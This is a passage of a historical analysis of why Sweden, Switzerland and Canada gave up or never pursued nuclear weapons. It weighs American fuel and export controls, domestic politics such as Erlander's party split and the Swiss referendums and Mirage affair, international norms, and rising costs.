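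The easing of the Cold War also fits the timing of Sweden's decisions fairly well. According to the Commission on Neutrality Policy, Swedes in the early 1950s saw a real danger of war, and the Soviet Union was the only other serious naval power in the Baltic. Over the next decade West Germany joined NATO and rearmed, while the Soviet navy shifted its main effort to the far north. Sweden also strengthened its own air force and armoured brigades. In 1949 Scandinavian defence experts thought their countries would need Western help almost from the start of a war. By 1965 the Supreme Commander thought Sweden would need that help only in some circumstances or in a long war, and he no longer asked for a bomb.

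The theory has more trouble explaining the years before that. Paul has to treat Sweden and Switzerland's part of Europe as a region of no more than moderate conflict to explain why they abstained. But in the 1950s many of their officers thought the region dangerous enough to justify a bomb. Paul could answer that he is explaining what governments finally chose, not what their officers wanted along the way. But the Swedish government itself spent about twenty years and a good deal of money keeping open an option that, by his theory, a prudent state had little reason to want.

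## The view that American pressure and control of supplies closed the option

By the mid-1960s Sweden's option to build a bomb was much harder to use than its planners had hoped in 1949, partly because of American policy. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since the start of the nuclear age the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among friends as well as enemies. Its tools have included treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action. On this account, the United States pursued the same policy when it protected a country, which made a bomb less desirable, and when it refused to sell that country uranium, which made a bomb harder to build.

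Such a policy seems to restrain even states whose civilian nuclear programmes might offer a way round it. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Their programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and the states are more vulnerable to sanctions. In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. They have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but they have had the less visible effect of deterring other governments from starting one.

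Sanctions of this kind came too late to explain why Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons. Miller argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book for the academic forum ISSF, also finds the argument convincing "from the mid-1970s onwards". By then both countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If American pressure closed the option for them, it must have worked mostly through the terms on which they could buy uranium, heavy water, reactors and arms.

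### From refusal to cheap fuel

The Americans took an interest in Swedish uranium before most Swedish ministers knew what it was for. On 27 July 1945, ten days before the bombing of Hiroshima, their ambassador asked the foreign ministry for an option on all Swedish production and a ban on exports. According to Jonter's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (1999), the Swedish government refused the option but promised in September to control exports, which satisfied Washington because it kept the uranium from the Soviet Union.

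In the spring of 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear trade, froze all nuclear exports to Sweden until it knew more about Swedish plans. That July it eased the freeze and instead left Swedish applications at the end of the queue. A professor at Uppsala waited a year and a half to learn that he could not have the particle accelerator drawings the University of California had promised him. The US government also held back equipment that would help Sweden extract its uranium. George Marshall, the Secretary of State, wrote in August 1948 that the "safest place for the Swedish Atomic Uranium is in the ground".

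This policy hindered Swedish research. It also made self-sufficiency look necessary, which pushed Sweden towards the kind of programme most useful for weapons.

President Eisenhower changed American policy in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered friendly countries nuclear materials and know-how for civilian use. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. As Jonter explains, American officials now thought they could control other countries' programmes better by helping them. American supplies to Sweden grew quickly.

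| Year | What the United States supplied or promised | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Research-reactor fuel with up to 6 kg of uranium-235, doubled in 1957 | No use for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose; American inspections |
| 1957 | 26 tonnes of heavy water | No American inspections |
| 1958 | Fuel with up to 200 kg of uranium-235, including 8 kg enriched to as much as 90 per cent | As in 1956, and reprocessing only in plants acceptable to the United States |
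| 1966 | Enough fuel for Sweden's first six power reactors, until 1996 | Peaceful use only |

The condition on reprocessing mattered most for weapons, because a country that cannot choose where to reprocess its used fuel does not control the plutonium it contains. The heavy water that AB Atomenergi bought in 1957, before the fuller agreement existed, was an unusual gap in the controls. It was about half the amount that the Ågesta reactor later held. Within weeks, Sweden asked for another 24 tonnes, and the commission insisted on inspections.

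Vattenfall, the state power company, complained that inspections would be troublesome. It suggested keeping American material in a few plants, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit the others. In practice the inspections were light. From 1960 one or two American officials came once or twice a year, and AB Atomenergi largely designed the reporting routines itself. The main dispute was about mixed fuel. If a batch was half Swedish and half American, the Americans claimed the right to control all of it, so the Swedes avoided mixing. Still, between 1964 and 1966 the inspectors also checked plutonium at FOA, the institute that would have designed a Swedish bomb.

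### How heavy water lost its civilian purpose

Heavy-water reactors made sense for Sweden while it could not get enriched uranium. Their advantage shrank when the United States began to sell it and then cut the price at the end of the 1950s. Jonter attributes the price cut to a wish to limit the spread of weapons. In his 1999 study he also lists a broader American aim of making other countries dependent on the United States for nuclear energy. A seller looking for customers would also have cut the price, so the cut alone does not show that the United States meant to limit the spread of weapons.

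Imported natural uranium was also cheaper than Sweden's own. Jonter's 2002 report cites a 1959 estimate that Swedish uranium would cost 70 per cent more. In 1999 he had written that imports were 70 per cent cheaper, which would make Swedish uranium more than three times as expensive. The later version is probably right, but either difference was large enough to matter to a power company. The experts who represented industry wanted to import, even if that meant accepting inspections.

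Sweden could have fuelled a heavy-water reactor with imported natural uranium, but once imports came with inspections, it could not use the resulting plutonium for weapons. The programme's military value therefore depended on Sweden's willingness to pay more for its own uranium.

Parliament approved the uranium works at Ranstad in 1960, but the power companies chose light-water reactors. In 1965 a private consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial power reactor, the 400-megawatt light-water Oskarshamn 1, from the Swedish company ASEA. Vattenfall ordered a light-water reactor for its Ringhals station in 1968. Bo Aler, who became head of AB Atomenergi in 1970, considered cheaper enriched uranium the most important reason why Marviken, the last heavy-water project, never ran. Marviken's safety problems and the commercial success of light-water reactors in the United States also counted against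 it.

A Swedish bomb was still possible, because Sweden could have built the separate plutonium reactor that AB Atomenergi recommended. But that reactor would have needed heavy water supplied without conditions, and the government would have had to admit what it was for. Because of American fuel policy, Sweden could no longer prepare for a bomb without deciding to build one.

### Missiles without warheads

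Swedish officials also tried to get nuclear weapons directly from the United States. In April 1956 Malte Jacobsson, who chaired the Swedish government's atomic committee, asked the head of the Atomic Energy Commission about buying perhaps 25 bombs and learned that American law forbade it. The following year Erik Boheman, the ambassador in Washington, raised the idea of buying Nike and Honest John missiles, which could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, hoping that the United States would supply nuclear warheads in an emergency. The State Department held that the law allowed this kind of nuclear cooperation only with countries that had a mutual defence arrangement with the United States, which Sweden could not enter without giving up its neutrality. Canada had such an arrangement, and its forces received Honest Johns with American warheads in 1964.

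If Washington refused to sell Sweden weapons, Sweden might build its own, and the United States would have no control over them. In May 1959 the State Department considered selling Sweden nuclear-capable weapons under joint control, or on the condition that Sweden use only American warheads. It recognised that either arrangement would depart sharply from Swedish neutrality. In April 1960 the National Security Council drew up a policy of discouraging a Swedish bomb while selling Sweden modern weapons systems without warheads, or licensing it to make them.

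Jonter thinks these missile sales gave Washington leverage over Sweden. That is plausible, since Sweden would have been weaker without the missiles, but there is little evidence that Washington used this leverage. Jonter's 1999 study, which covers American files up to 1960, describes no threat to withhold missiles or fuel unless Sweden gave up the bomb.

Torsten Magnusson of FOA had asked an American attaché whether a Swedish decision to acquire nuclear weapons would reduce American help. The State Department took up the matter in a letter to its Stockholm embassy in April 1956, writing that an attempt to obtain tactical bombs "would not preclude continued assistance" with peaceful atomic energy. Jonter presents this letter as evidence that the law forbade such assistance, but the words he quotes mean the opposite. At least one senior Swede was therefore worried about something like the sanctions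 Miller describes, at a time when Washington did not plan to impose them.

Swedish officials had also seen the United States freeze some arms sales to their country when it declined to join NATO, then relax the restrictions once the alliance existed. Arne Lundberg, the top official at the foreign ministry, made this comparison in 1954 when he suggested that the ban on selling nuclear weapons might change too.

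The arms sales may have worked better as a substitute for the bomb than as a threat. The Americans who wrote the 1960 policy thought that Sweden could not afford to modernise its other forces while building nuclear weapons, and that the West would gain more from the modernisation. Access to good missiles made modernisation more attractive to Swedish officers. Arms sales probably mattered less in Switzerland. The early Cold War technological ties that Nilsson and Wyss traced gave Washington some influence there, but the aircraft Swiss planners had in mind to carry a bomb was the French Mirage.

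### Thirty years of fuel for Switzerland

In a research plan published in Jonter and Rosengren (2012), *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, Jonter proposes to test the hypothesis that neutral Sweden and Switzerland tied their weapons plans to civilian nuclear energy and so became dependent on American technology, against their intentions. On this hypothesis, their dependence allowed the United States to steer them away from weapons. The Swiss did become dependent, but the diplomatic record suggests that they did so willingly.

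Switzerland signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in June 1956. Tudda, a historian at the State Department, gives a small example of American controls. In 1963 two Swiss companies each asked to import 10,001 curies of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in watches and to boost nuclear weapons. Together the requests exceeded the American limit by two curies. The Swiss scientific attaché in Washington offered to keep the total below the limit because his government preferred to avoid special safeguards. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed the full amount, but only after he personally assured it that Switzerland would accept the safeguards.

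Power reactors created a much larger dependence. In August 1964 the Swiss government announced that a private company had begun building a nuclear power station with General Electric and Westinghouse. The American embassy reported that the Swiss wanted nuclear power partly to avoid pressure from foreign suppliers of oil and coal. But they would now rely on a foreign supplier for uranium. In negotiations for a new agreement in 1965, the American draft covered nuclear materials for only five to seven years, and the Swiss attaché asked for thirty. Charles Thomas of the State Department objected that the United States could not commit its enrichment plants so far ahead without definite projects, but then gave way.

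Urs Hochstrasser, who had helped write the 1963 study of a Swiss bomb, was one of the people most eager for the agreement. In January 1965, just over a year after finishing the study, he told the Americans that Switzerland had "no time to lose".

American conditions would have kept the army from using these power reactors to make plutonium, but not from developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Switzerland's own finance administration blocked the centrifuge work.

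### Canada had its own supplies

American control of supplies cannot explain the Canadian case, because Canada had its own uranium, heavy water and plutonium-producing reactors. Canada also stayed with heavy-water reactors despite cheap American fuel, and went on to develop and export the CANDU.

The McMahon Act withheld American weapons information from Canada, but Britain was under the same restriction and still built a bomb. A defender of the supply argument could reply that Washington had no need to press Canada harder, because nobody in power in Canada was trying to build one. This is probably true, but it means that something other than American pressure kept Canada from trying.

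### Whether Sweden was pushed

Sweden tried to loosen the American terms. In 1957 and 1958 it wanted to amend its agreement, but the United States insisted on a new ten-year one, and Sweden gave in. An official briefing for the talks suggested pointing out that 8 kilograms of uranium-235 was not enough for a weapon, so the Swedes knew the Americans were worried about weapons.

But the Swedes had asked for the American fuel and kept asking for more. The United States contributed 350,000 dollars to Sweden's second research reactor, and Jonter doubts that the civilian programme could have developed so quickly without American help. Even the weapons researchers benefited from data that the United States released in Geneva in 1955. The power companies wanted cheap electricity and a reliable supply of fuel, and the American offer was better for them than the Swedish alternative.

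The timing also suggests that Sweden was accepting a bargain more than yielding to pressure. In 1960 parliament knew that Swedish uranium was more expensive and paid for it anyway. By the time the consortium ordered Oskarshamn 1 in 1965, the Supreme Commander was no longer asking for nuclear weapons. A government that still badly wanted the option could have kept paying for it. Low fuel prices probably had such a large effect because support for the bomb was already weakening, although the delays and rising costs of the civilian programme may have weakened that support further. Some of the spending on heavy water also had purposes other than a bomb, since the government still wanted to finish Marviken, in the name of self-sufficiency, after it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

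In his 2010 article, Jonter lists American policy as one of several reasons Sweden gave up, along with public opposition, stronger international norms, and the conflict between cheap nuclear power and keeping the weapons option open. American policy worsened that last conflict by making independence more expensive every year. It also suited a divided government, because ministers could accept American fuel one agreement at a time without announcing that they were giving up the bomb.

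## The view that domestic politics and national self-image decided the matter

The Swedish government was divided over the bomb because its leading party, the Social Democrats, included both the bomb's firmest opponents and the prime minister, who at first wanted one. Many Swedes think this domestic argument settled the question. In a speech published by the peace group CPDCS, a Swedish campaigner claims that the weapons programme would have succeeded if public opinion and the Social Democratic women had not persuaded the party to say no. Scholars who favour domestic explanations often add that a country's self-image affects whether its leaders want a bomb.

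### The split in the Social Democratic Party

For nine years, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb. Then in 1954 Supreme Commander Nils Swedlund publicly called for one, which forced the parties to take sides. By 1955, according to Jonter, the Conservatives wanted the bomb, the Liberals leaned towards it without committing themselves, and the Centre Party had no position. Leading Social Democrats disagreed with each other, and their party also had a pacifist wing that opposed any expansion of the armed forces. This wing included the Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson, which became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

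Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, knew more about nuclear matters than most heads of government. He had studied some physics at university, and an old college friend, the Lund physics professor Torsten Gustafson, advised him. Erlander wanted his party to agree on a position before he negotiated with the other parties, and to avoid an open debate in the meantime.

The party board first discussed the bomb in February 1956. Erlander had consulted leading colleagues beforehand, and he proposed postponing the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about how to make a bomb, and that a Swedish decision to build one would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Waiting would also give opponents time to campaign and supporters time to prepare. But Thorsson announced that her federation would oppose the bomb in public, and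 she and Ulla Lindström, a minister in Erlander's cabinet, walked out in protest. The board agreed to wait until 1958.

The disarmament campaigner Maj Britt Theorin writes in *Ratificera kärnvapenavtalet* (2020) that open protest of this kind was very unusual among Social Democrats. She recalls that male politicians had the most faith in nuclear weapons and argued that Swedish boys should not have worse weapons than the enemy. In her account, the protest led to an inquiry with Olof Palme, a future prime minister, as its secretary. She writes that Palme and Erlander both favoured the bomb, but that the inquiry concluded Sweden should not have one.

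The result was less final than that suggests. Erlander set up the inquiry in December 1958, chaired it himself and appointed members from both sides. A year later it concluded that parliament could put off the decision until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments would show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear weapons. Although the opponents had not won, they had made it very hard for the bomb's supporters to get their way without splitting the party.

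### The campaign and the disarmament diplomats

In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition against a Swedish bomb. The petition became the basis of a campaign group, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons (AMSA, from its Swedish initials). The group recruited from a fairly broad political spectrum and sent prominent academics and cultural figures to speak at debates. It did not let communists speak for it or hold prominent positions, because opponents and newspapers could have used them to discredit the campaign. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also opposed the bomb. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject.

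Erlander's own doubts about the bomb began in 1957, and he wrote in his memoirs that he had needed "considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a position he found satisfactory. He did not come out against the bomb at this stage, even to other Social Democratic leaders. He let the public discussion continue, which gave the campaigners room to make their case, while he sought agreement with the Liberals and the Centre Party.

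Meanwhile Thorsson organised local meetings, and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, took up disarmament at the United Nations. In January 1957 Sweden joined the Security Council and proposed a pause in nuclear testing. Undén's diplomacy must have made a Swedish bomb more awkward, since Sweden would have been starting its own programme while asking the great powers to stop testing.

By 1961 Erlander had come to share Undén's view that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. They agreed that Sweden should work for disarmament and a peaceful international order, instead of adapting its defence to whatever weapons other countries developed. Undén asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to design a disarmament programme. In 1962 Sweden joined the new Eighteen Nations Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United Nations had created to get the United States and the Soviet Union to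 negotiate. Myrdal led the Swedish work there. She received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

In a paper published in Japan, Jonter stresses how much political effort the Swedish government put into building a legal framework against the spread of nuclear weapons while giving up its own plans to build them. By the late 1960s, he writes, Sweden had come to see nuclear weapons as a threat to its survival rather than protection.

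Disarmament also became part of how Swedes saw their country. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *NATO, nuclear weapons and disarmament* describes neutrality and nuclear disarmament as historically central to national identity in Sweden and Finland. Stockholm University's profile *Emma Rosengren* summarises the researcher's argument that Sweden rebuilt a white, masculine image of itself by renouncing nuclear weapons and working for disarmament in the 1950s and 1960s.

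But Sweden's image as a champion of disarmament mostly formed during the policy change it is supposed to explain. In the mid-1950s, supporters of the bomb could appeal to Swedish non-alignment as easily as opponents. The image better explains why Sweden did not later return to the idea of building a bomb. Even now that Sweden belongs to NATO and its politicians discuss hosting allied nuclear weapons in wartime, the Polish research institute OSW (2026) finds no political or public support for a national bomb.

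### Whether Swedish opinion led policy or followed it

In a 1957 poll, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted nuclear weapons, 36 per cent were against and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965, only 17 per cent were in favour, with 69 per cent against and 14 per cent unsure. A government could hardly ignore such a swing, but two polls eight years apart do not show when opinion shifted. Several of the important steps came between the two polls, including parliament's choice of protection research in July 1958 and Erlander's change of mind.

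Erlander began to have doubts in the year of the first poll, which found slightly more supporters of the bomb than opponents. Public hostility therefore cannot have been what first made him hesitate. Swedes never voted on the bomb. Their 1957 referendum was about pensions, although the *Referendum study 1957*, which interviewed voters beforehand, also covered the atomic bomb.

The opponents inside the party are a more likely early influence. Erlander could tolerate an evenly divided public, but his government depended on a party that might split. The women's federation probably mattered more in 1958 than in 1956, when Erlander could truthfully argue that the government knew too little to decide. By 1958 the defence researchers at FOA thought they knew enough, so the party's division became a larger part of the reason to wait.

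After that, opinion probably followed the politicians at least as much as it led them. Jonter believes that Undén's work for disarmament greatly influenced the Swedish public. By 1965 Swedes had been hearing their foreign ministry argue for disarmament for eight years. An encyclopedia article, *Swedish nuclear weapons program*, says that Social Democratic leaders also publicly adopted some of their opponents' language. This largely co-opted the opponents, AMSA became less active, and the peace movement turned to the great powers' arsenals. If that is right, the movement was already past its peak when the government refused FOA's request for money in the 1966 budget. The movement also had not stopped the technical preparations, which continued as protection research.

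Jonter lists several causes of the Swedish decision but finds it hard to imagine the same outcome without Erlander's skilful management. He also concludes, more generally, that a bomb takes so long to develop that opponents in an open, democratic country have time to organise. Paul Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, gives more weight to strategic risk and to what a bomb would have cost the welfare state. He sees a series of decisions shaped by international, domestic and cultural factors.

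These two readings are fairly easy to reconcile. Erlander gave Undén a strategic reason in 1961, but he had five years to reach it partly because Thorsson's wing had made it so risky for the party to approve a bomb early. Without that opposition, he might have committed Sweden to a bomb while he still wanted one. Even then, the lack of plutonium would have delayed the weapon, and a later government could have cancelled it.

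### Two Swiss referendums

Unlike their Swedish counterparts, Swiss opponents of the bomb could force a national vote on changing the constitution if they collected enough signatures. In 1958 the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament began collecting signatures for a ban on making, importing, transporting, storing or using nuclear weapons. It submitted the proposal in April 1959. In July the Social Democratic Party submitted a milder one, which would have required a referendum before the army could acquire nuclear weapons.

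The Federal Council opposed both. As Stussi-Lauterburg recounts, it told parliament in July 1961 that it had not decided to acquire nuclear weapons and was not about to, because nobody was offering them on terms compatible with Swiss sovereignty and neutrality. It wanted to leave the question open in case that changed. A campaign committee against the ban went further, arguing that renouncing nuclear weapons would hollow out Switzerland's armed neutrality. One of its press releases was titled "Wanting to be neutral means needing to be strong!"

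Voters rejected both proposals by wide margins. Constitutional changes also need a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states), some of which count as half a vote.

| Date | Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Cantons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons | 286,895 (35%) | 537,138 (65%) | 4 and 18 |
| 26 May 1963 | Require a referendum before acquiring them | 274,061 (38%) | 451,238 (62%) | 4½ and 17½ |

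In November 1962, before the second vote and while the American naval quarantine of Cuba was still in force, the Federal Council argued that decisions about defence should not be made in the "passionate atmosphere" of a referendum. It added that if the government kept the details of a weapon secret, voters might choose wrongly because they did not know enough. If it published them, the supplier might refuse to deliver, or an enemy might learn how the weapon worked.

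The results are evidence against the idea that a peace-loving public kept Switzerland from building the bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg calls the 1962 vote a "stimulating signal", because planners worked harder after it and produced their main study of a Swiss bomb the following year. However, many people who voted against a ban may have trusted the government to decide, or disliked putting defence policy in the constitution. More than a third of voters wanted to bind the government, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War. Only men voted, since Swiss women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971, whereas in Sweden women had led the opposition to the bomb inside the governing party.

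The Swiss Social Democrats lost their referendum, but from the end of 1959 they held two of the seven cabinet seats under an informal agreement among the main parties. One of their ministers, Willy Spühler, could do more against a Swiss bomb in the cabinet than his party had managed in the referendum.

A scandal over the Mirage fighters probably hurt the bomb's supporters more than either vote helped them. In April 1964 the Federal Council asked parliament for more than 560 million extra francs to pay for the aircraft. Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigating commission, which found that the government had misled it. The order shrank from 100 aircraft to 57, and the Chief of the General Staff and the head of the air force lost their posts. Stussi-Lauterburg considers the affair the turning point for the Swiss bomb, because parliament stopped trusting the cabinet and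 the cabinet the defence ministry. A nuclear weapons programme would have depended on the same ministry's estimates.

### What neutrality required

The political scientist Ursula Jasper argues that Switzerland gave up pursuing nuclear weapons because the Swiss came to understand their neutrality differently. She studied the government's public statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by other groups. Scholars such as T.V. Paul, who argue that Switzerland lost interest because the danger had passed, treat threats as plain facts. Jasper thinks historians also have to explain why people came to see a situation as threatening and why they thought a particular weapon was the answer.

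Jasper starts from the vagueness of neutrality, which the Swiss constitution mentions twice but never defines. In the late 1950s the government understood it as armed self-reliance. The government reasoned that a neutral country had no allies and so needed the most effective weapons it could get, and the declaration of July 1958 linked this need to a centuries-old tradition of self-defence. During the 1960s, officials spoke more about international cooperation. Jasper traces this change through the government's message on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and Spühler's defence of the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Once ministers thought that treaties made a small neutral country safer, they could no longer easily argue that neutrality required a bomb. She also thinks the Mirage affair made the public more sceptical of the army's large projects and of the idea that the army alone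 could protect the country.

This helps explain why the invasion of Czechoslovakia did not strengthen support for a Swiss bomb the way the invasion of Hungary had. However, Jasper relies mainly on public statements, which weakens the argument. A government that gave up the bomb because of its cost, or because it distrusted its generals, would still have needed a respectable public reason, and it could have cited cooperation.

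The change was less complete in private. Even Nello Celio wanted something in return for signing the treaty, and the General Staff was still planning an arsenal in 1968. The foreign ministry seems to have adopted the new understanding of neutrality well before the army did. That may have been enough, since the foreign ministry was responsible for the treaty.

In both Switzerland and Sweden, neutrality served to justify opposite policies on nuclear weapons within about ten years. A neutral self-image alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a country will want a bomb. It mattered more who could define neutrality, and in both countries that was increasingly the foreign ministers rather than military officers.

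### Norms, and leaders' ideas of their nation

Two broader theories connect nuclear decisions to ideas and identity. The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms*, argues that the movement against the spread of nuclear weapons created an international social environment that influences how leaders think about them. She distinguishes three ways this can lead a state to abstain:

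- Persuasion: its leaders really change their minds about what they want.
- Social conformity: they still want what they wanted before, but abstain to gain approval or avoid disapproval.
- Identification: they follow the example of a country that matters to them.

Rublee thinks social psychology can help explain why only four states acquired nuclear weapons in the almost forty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

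Sweden is one of the five countries in her book, and Erlander looks like a case of persuasion. His diaries and his talks with Undén are unusually good evidence, because a leader who has changed his mind outwardly looks much like one who is conforming. But Sweden also helped create the norm, proposing a pause in testing eleven years before the treaty existed. International norms can therefore hardly have started the Swedish change, though they may have reinforced it.

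Rublee's book does not cover Switzerland, but social conformity would fit the Swiss army well. After the government signed the treaty, the army's planners still wanted Switzerland to be able to build a bomb, but they limited themselves to what the treaty allowed.

Her theory cannot explain why Canada abstained. Scholars who write of a "nuclear taboo" mostly mean a taboo on using nuclear weapons, and Khazaeli argues that no such taboo took hold until the 1960s. C.D. Howe made his statement to the Canadian parliament in 1945, well before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for worldwide nuclear disarmament at the United Nations in 1959. Identification with other countries would have pushed Canada towards a bomb, because the two it followed most closely, Britain and the United States, both built one. Norms might better explain why Canada later gave up its American warheads.

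Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, begins with individual leaders in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He describes the decision to build a bomb as "a leap into the dark", so risky and uncertain that most leaders who could take it do not want to. Those who want to, he argues, see their nation as naturally opposed to some rival, and as that rival's equal or superior. Fear makes them feel they need the bomb, and pride makes them confident they can manage the consequences. Hymans calls them oppositional nationalists and thinks they are rare, which would explain why so few capable countries have nuclear weapons.

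Canada fits this theory best of the three. Its leaders had no great-power ambitions, and Mackenzie King, a cautious prime minister, designed his foreign policy to avoid divisive debates at home. Khazaeli believes King understood the prestige a bomb would bring Britain but did not want it for Canada. After the McMahon Act, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on a bomb with "a bloody Union Jack on top of it". The contrast supports Hymans, although Britain was also much closer to the Soviet army and, unlike Canada, could not count on American protection.

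Hymans's theory also predicts that Swedish leaders would hesitate before a final decision. Erlander did, and nothing in his handling of the issue suggests he thought Sweden was the Soviet Union's equal. But it is then unclear why he favoured a bomb in the first place and let the preparations go on for so long.

Etienne Primault, the Swiss air force commander who imagined dropping atomic bombs on Moscow, may have been close to the oppositional nationalist Hymans describes. But neither he nor any single minister could make the decision. An oppositional nationalist in the seven-member cabinet would have had to persuade at least three colleagues, so Hymans's theory is less useful for Switzerland than for a country with one dominant leader.

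Hymans tested his ideas on France, Australia, Argentina and India. A fair test on Canada, Sweden and Switzerland would use earlier speeches on other subjects to classify how King, Erlander and the Swiss ministers saw their nations, before looking at what they did about nuclear weapons. Inferring those views from the fact that they built no bomb would not test the ideas, because it would assume that the views explain the decision.

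## The view that cost and repeated postponement let the option lapse

A government can also end up without a bomb because it keeps putting other purchases first and postponing the decision. On this view, Sweden and Switzerland could go without one even with no American promise or change of mind, because their armed forces had other uses for the money and the choice changed the longer ministers waited. The argument explains little about Canada, where the armed forces never asked for a Canadian warhead and the cabinet had no decision to postpone.

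### What the Swedish services stood to lose

In 1956 a group working on FOA's long-term plans told the Supreme Commander that Swedish nuclear weapons should have the highest priority. By 1965 his successor was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for money to continue research. Jonter traces part of this retreat to a quarrel over the budget. Aircraft would carry most of the weapons, so army and navy officers expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money and feared their own services would lose out.

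The Swedish air force had reason to be wary of the bomb because it was developing an expensive new fighter, presumably the Viggen. If Sweden went ahead with the bomb, the government might order fewer of the aircraft or cancel them. The air force would need a new fighter whether or not Sweden had nuclear weapons.

The group that planned a hundred tactical weapons in 1962 had tried to calm such fears by putting the cost at no more than 5 per cent of the defence budget and saying it saw no risk of significant cuts to other weapons. The services evidently weren't convinced. A new estimate in 1963 was 2,200 million kronor, more than the most expensive version from 1962, though Jonter notes that it probably included interest and repayments. A small share of the whole budget is also a much larger share of the money left for new equipment after staff and running costs.

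It is hard to say how much the quarrel mattered on its own, because Swedish officers were rethinking the military use of nuclear weapons in the same years. Officers who doubted the weapons' value would naturally have objected more to their price.

### The Mirage affair

In Switzerland, the bomb competed for money with the aircraft that planners wanted to carry it. On 28 February 1964 the defence minister, Paul Chaudet, told an irritated cabinet that the 100 Mirage fighters would cost far more than the 871 million francs parliament had voted three years earlier (Modoux, *Du Mirage au Gripen*, 2014). In April the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs, an overrun of two-thirds.

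Costs had risen quickly while the air force kept changing the design. According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Le insidie di un acquisto di aerei da combattimento*, the parliamentary inquiry criticised the air force's expensive perfectionism and the slanted information parliament had received. It also questioned the mobile defence strategy for which the army had wanted the aircraft.

The affair removed several of the bomb's most important supporters. The cabinet suspended Etienne Primault, the head of the air force, and Jakob Annasohn resigned as Chief of the General Staff at almost the same time. Chaudet stayed in office until November 1966, when he resigned under pressure from his own party. His successor, Nello Celio, soon cut the planners' proposed staff to two or three.

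Cost was probably a smaller obstacle than the loss of trust. In November 1963 Eugen Studer, the head of planning on the General Staff, estimated that enriched-uranium bombs would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, about half of what 100 Mirages would have cost after the overrun. Even if the bombs had overrun by the same two-thirds, they would have cost about 1,200 million francs, still less than the aircraft. But Stussi-Lauterburg points out that the 20 million francs Annasohn wanted for studies implied this much larger sum later. In 1964 few politicians wanted to start another big military project based on the defence ministry's figures.

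Stussi-Lauterburg calls the affair the deciding turn in the Swiss efforts, perhaps too strongly. The cabinet had already forbidden approaches to foreign suppliers in 1960, and Willy Spühler had spoken against a Swiss bomb three months before Chaudet's confession. The cabinet also still approved further studies in January 1966, after the affair. The scandal seems to have taken money and advocates away from a project that several ministers were already reluctant to start.

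The inquiry also led to the creation of the post of chief of armament, to control military purchases. Years later, this official and his staff steered the last Swiss nuclear committee away from weapon technology.

### The accident at Lucens

Switzerland lost its own line of reactors in the same decade. The Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, in *Lucens*, describes the experimental power station at Lucens, in the canton of Vaud, as the first purely Swiss one. Its builders put it inside a rock cavern. They wanted it to produce electricity and lead to a reactor labelled "Made in Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Historic nuclear accident dashed Swiss atomic dreams* (2019).

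On 21 January 1969, soon after the plant began operating, a fuel rod melted and a pressure tube burst. Plans for a Swiss-made reactor ended with the accident, which remains the worst in Swiss nuclear history. The journalist Thomas Weibel thinks the country narrowly avoided disaster (Weibel (2026), in *Switzerland’s brush with nuclear disaster*).

Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten months after the accident, but the accident probably had little to do with that decision. Swiss power companies had been turning to American light-water reactors since 1964, so a Swiss design already had few potential customers. Since 1963, the army's planners had preferred enriched uranium, which can be produced without a reactor, because the plutonium route would have cost almost three times as much. Three months after the accident, the defence ministry set up its committee for keeping Switzerland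 able to start a weapons programme.

The Lucens accident did remove a possible way of sharing the cost with a civilian programme. In Sweden the civilian programme paid for years of work that a plutonium bomb would also have needed. After Lucens, a Swiss government that wanted plutonium without foreign conditions would have had to pay for a reactor as a military project.

### Poorer countries that paid

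Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons although they were much poorer than Sweden or Switzerland, so high cost alone cannot explain abstention. The comparison is imperfect because both countries also had help that the two European neutrals lacked. In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang groups them with Israel as states that developed the bomb under the shelter of a larger ally. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and China tolerated North Korea's. Such tolerance lowers the risk of sanctions or attack, but the two governments still had to pay for their programmes.

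Cost seems to decide the matter only when a government does not feel a strong need for the weapon. The Swedish record fits this fairly well. In 1956 the bomb was at the top of the military's list, but by 1965 the Supreme Commander no longer requested it. Cost estimates rose over those years, partly because later ones included aircraft and missiles. Sweden could have afforded even the highest share of the defence budget that planners calculated, but the services no longer wanted the bomb enough to give up other things for it.

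### Three Swedish postponements

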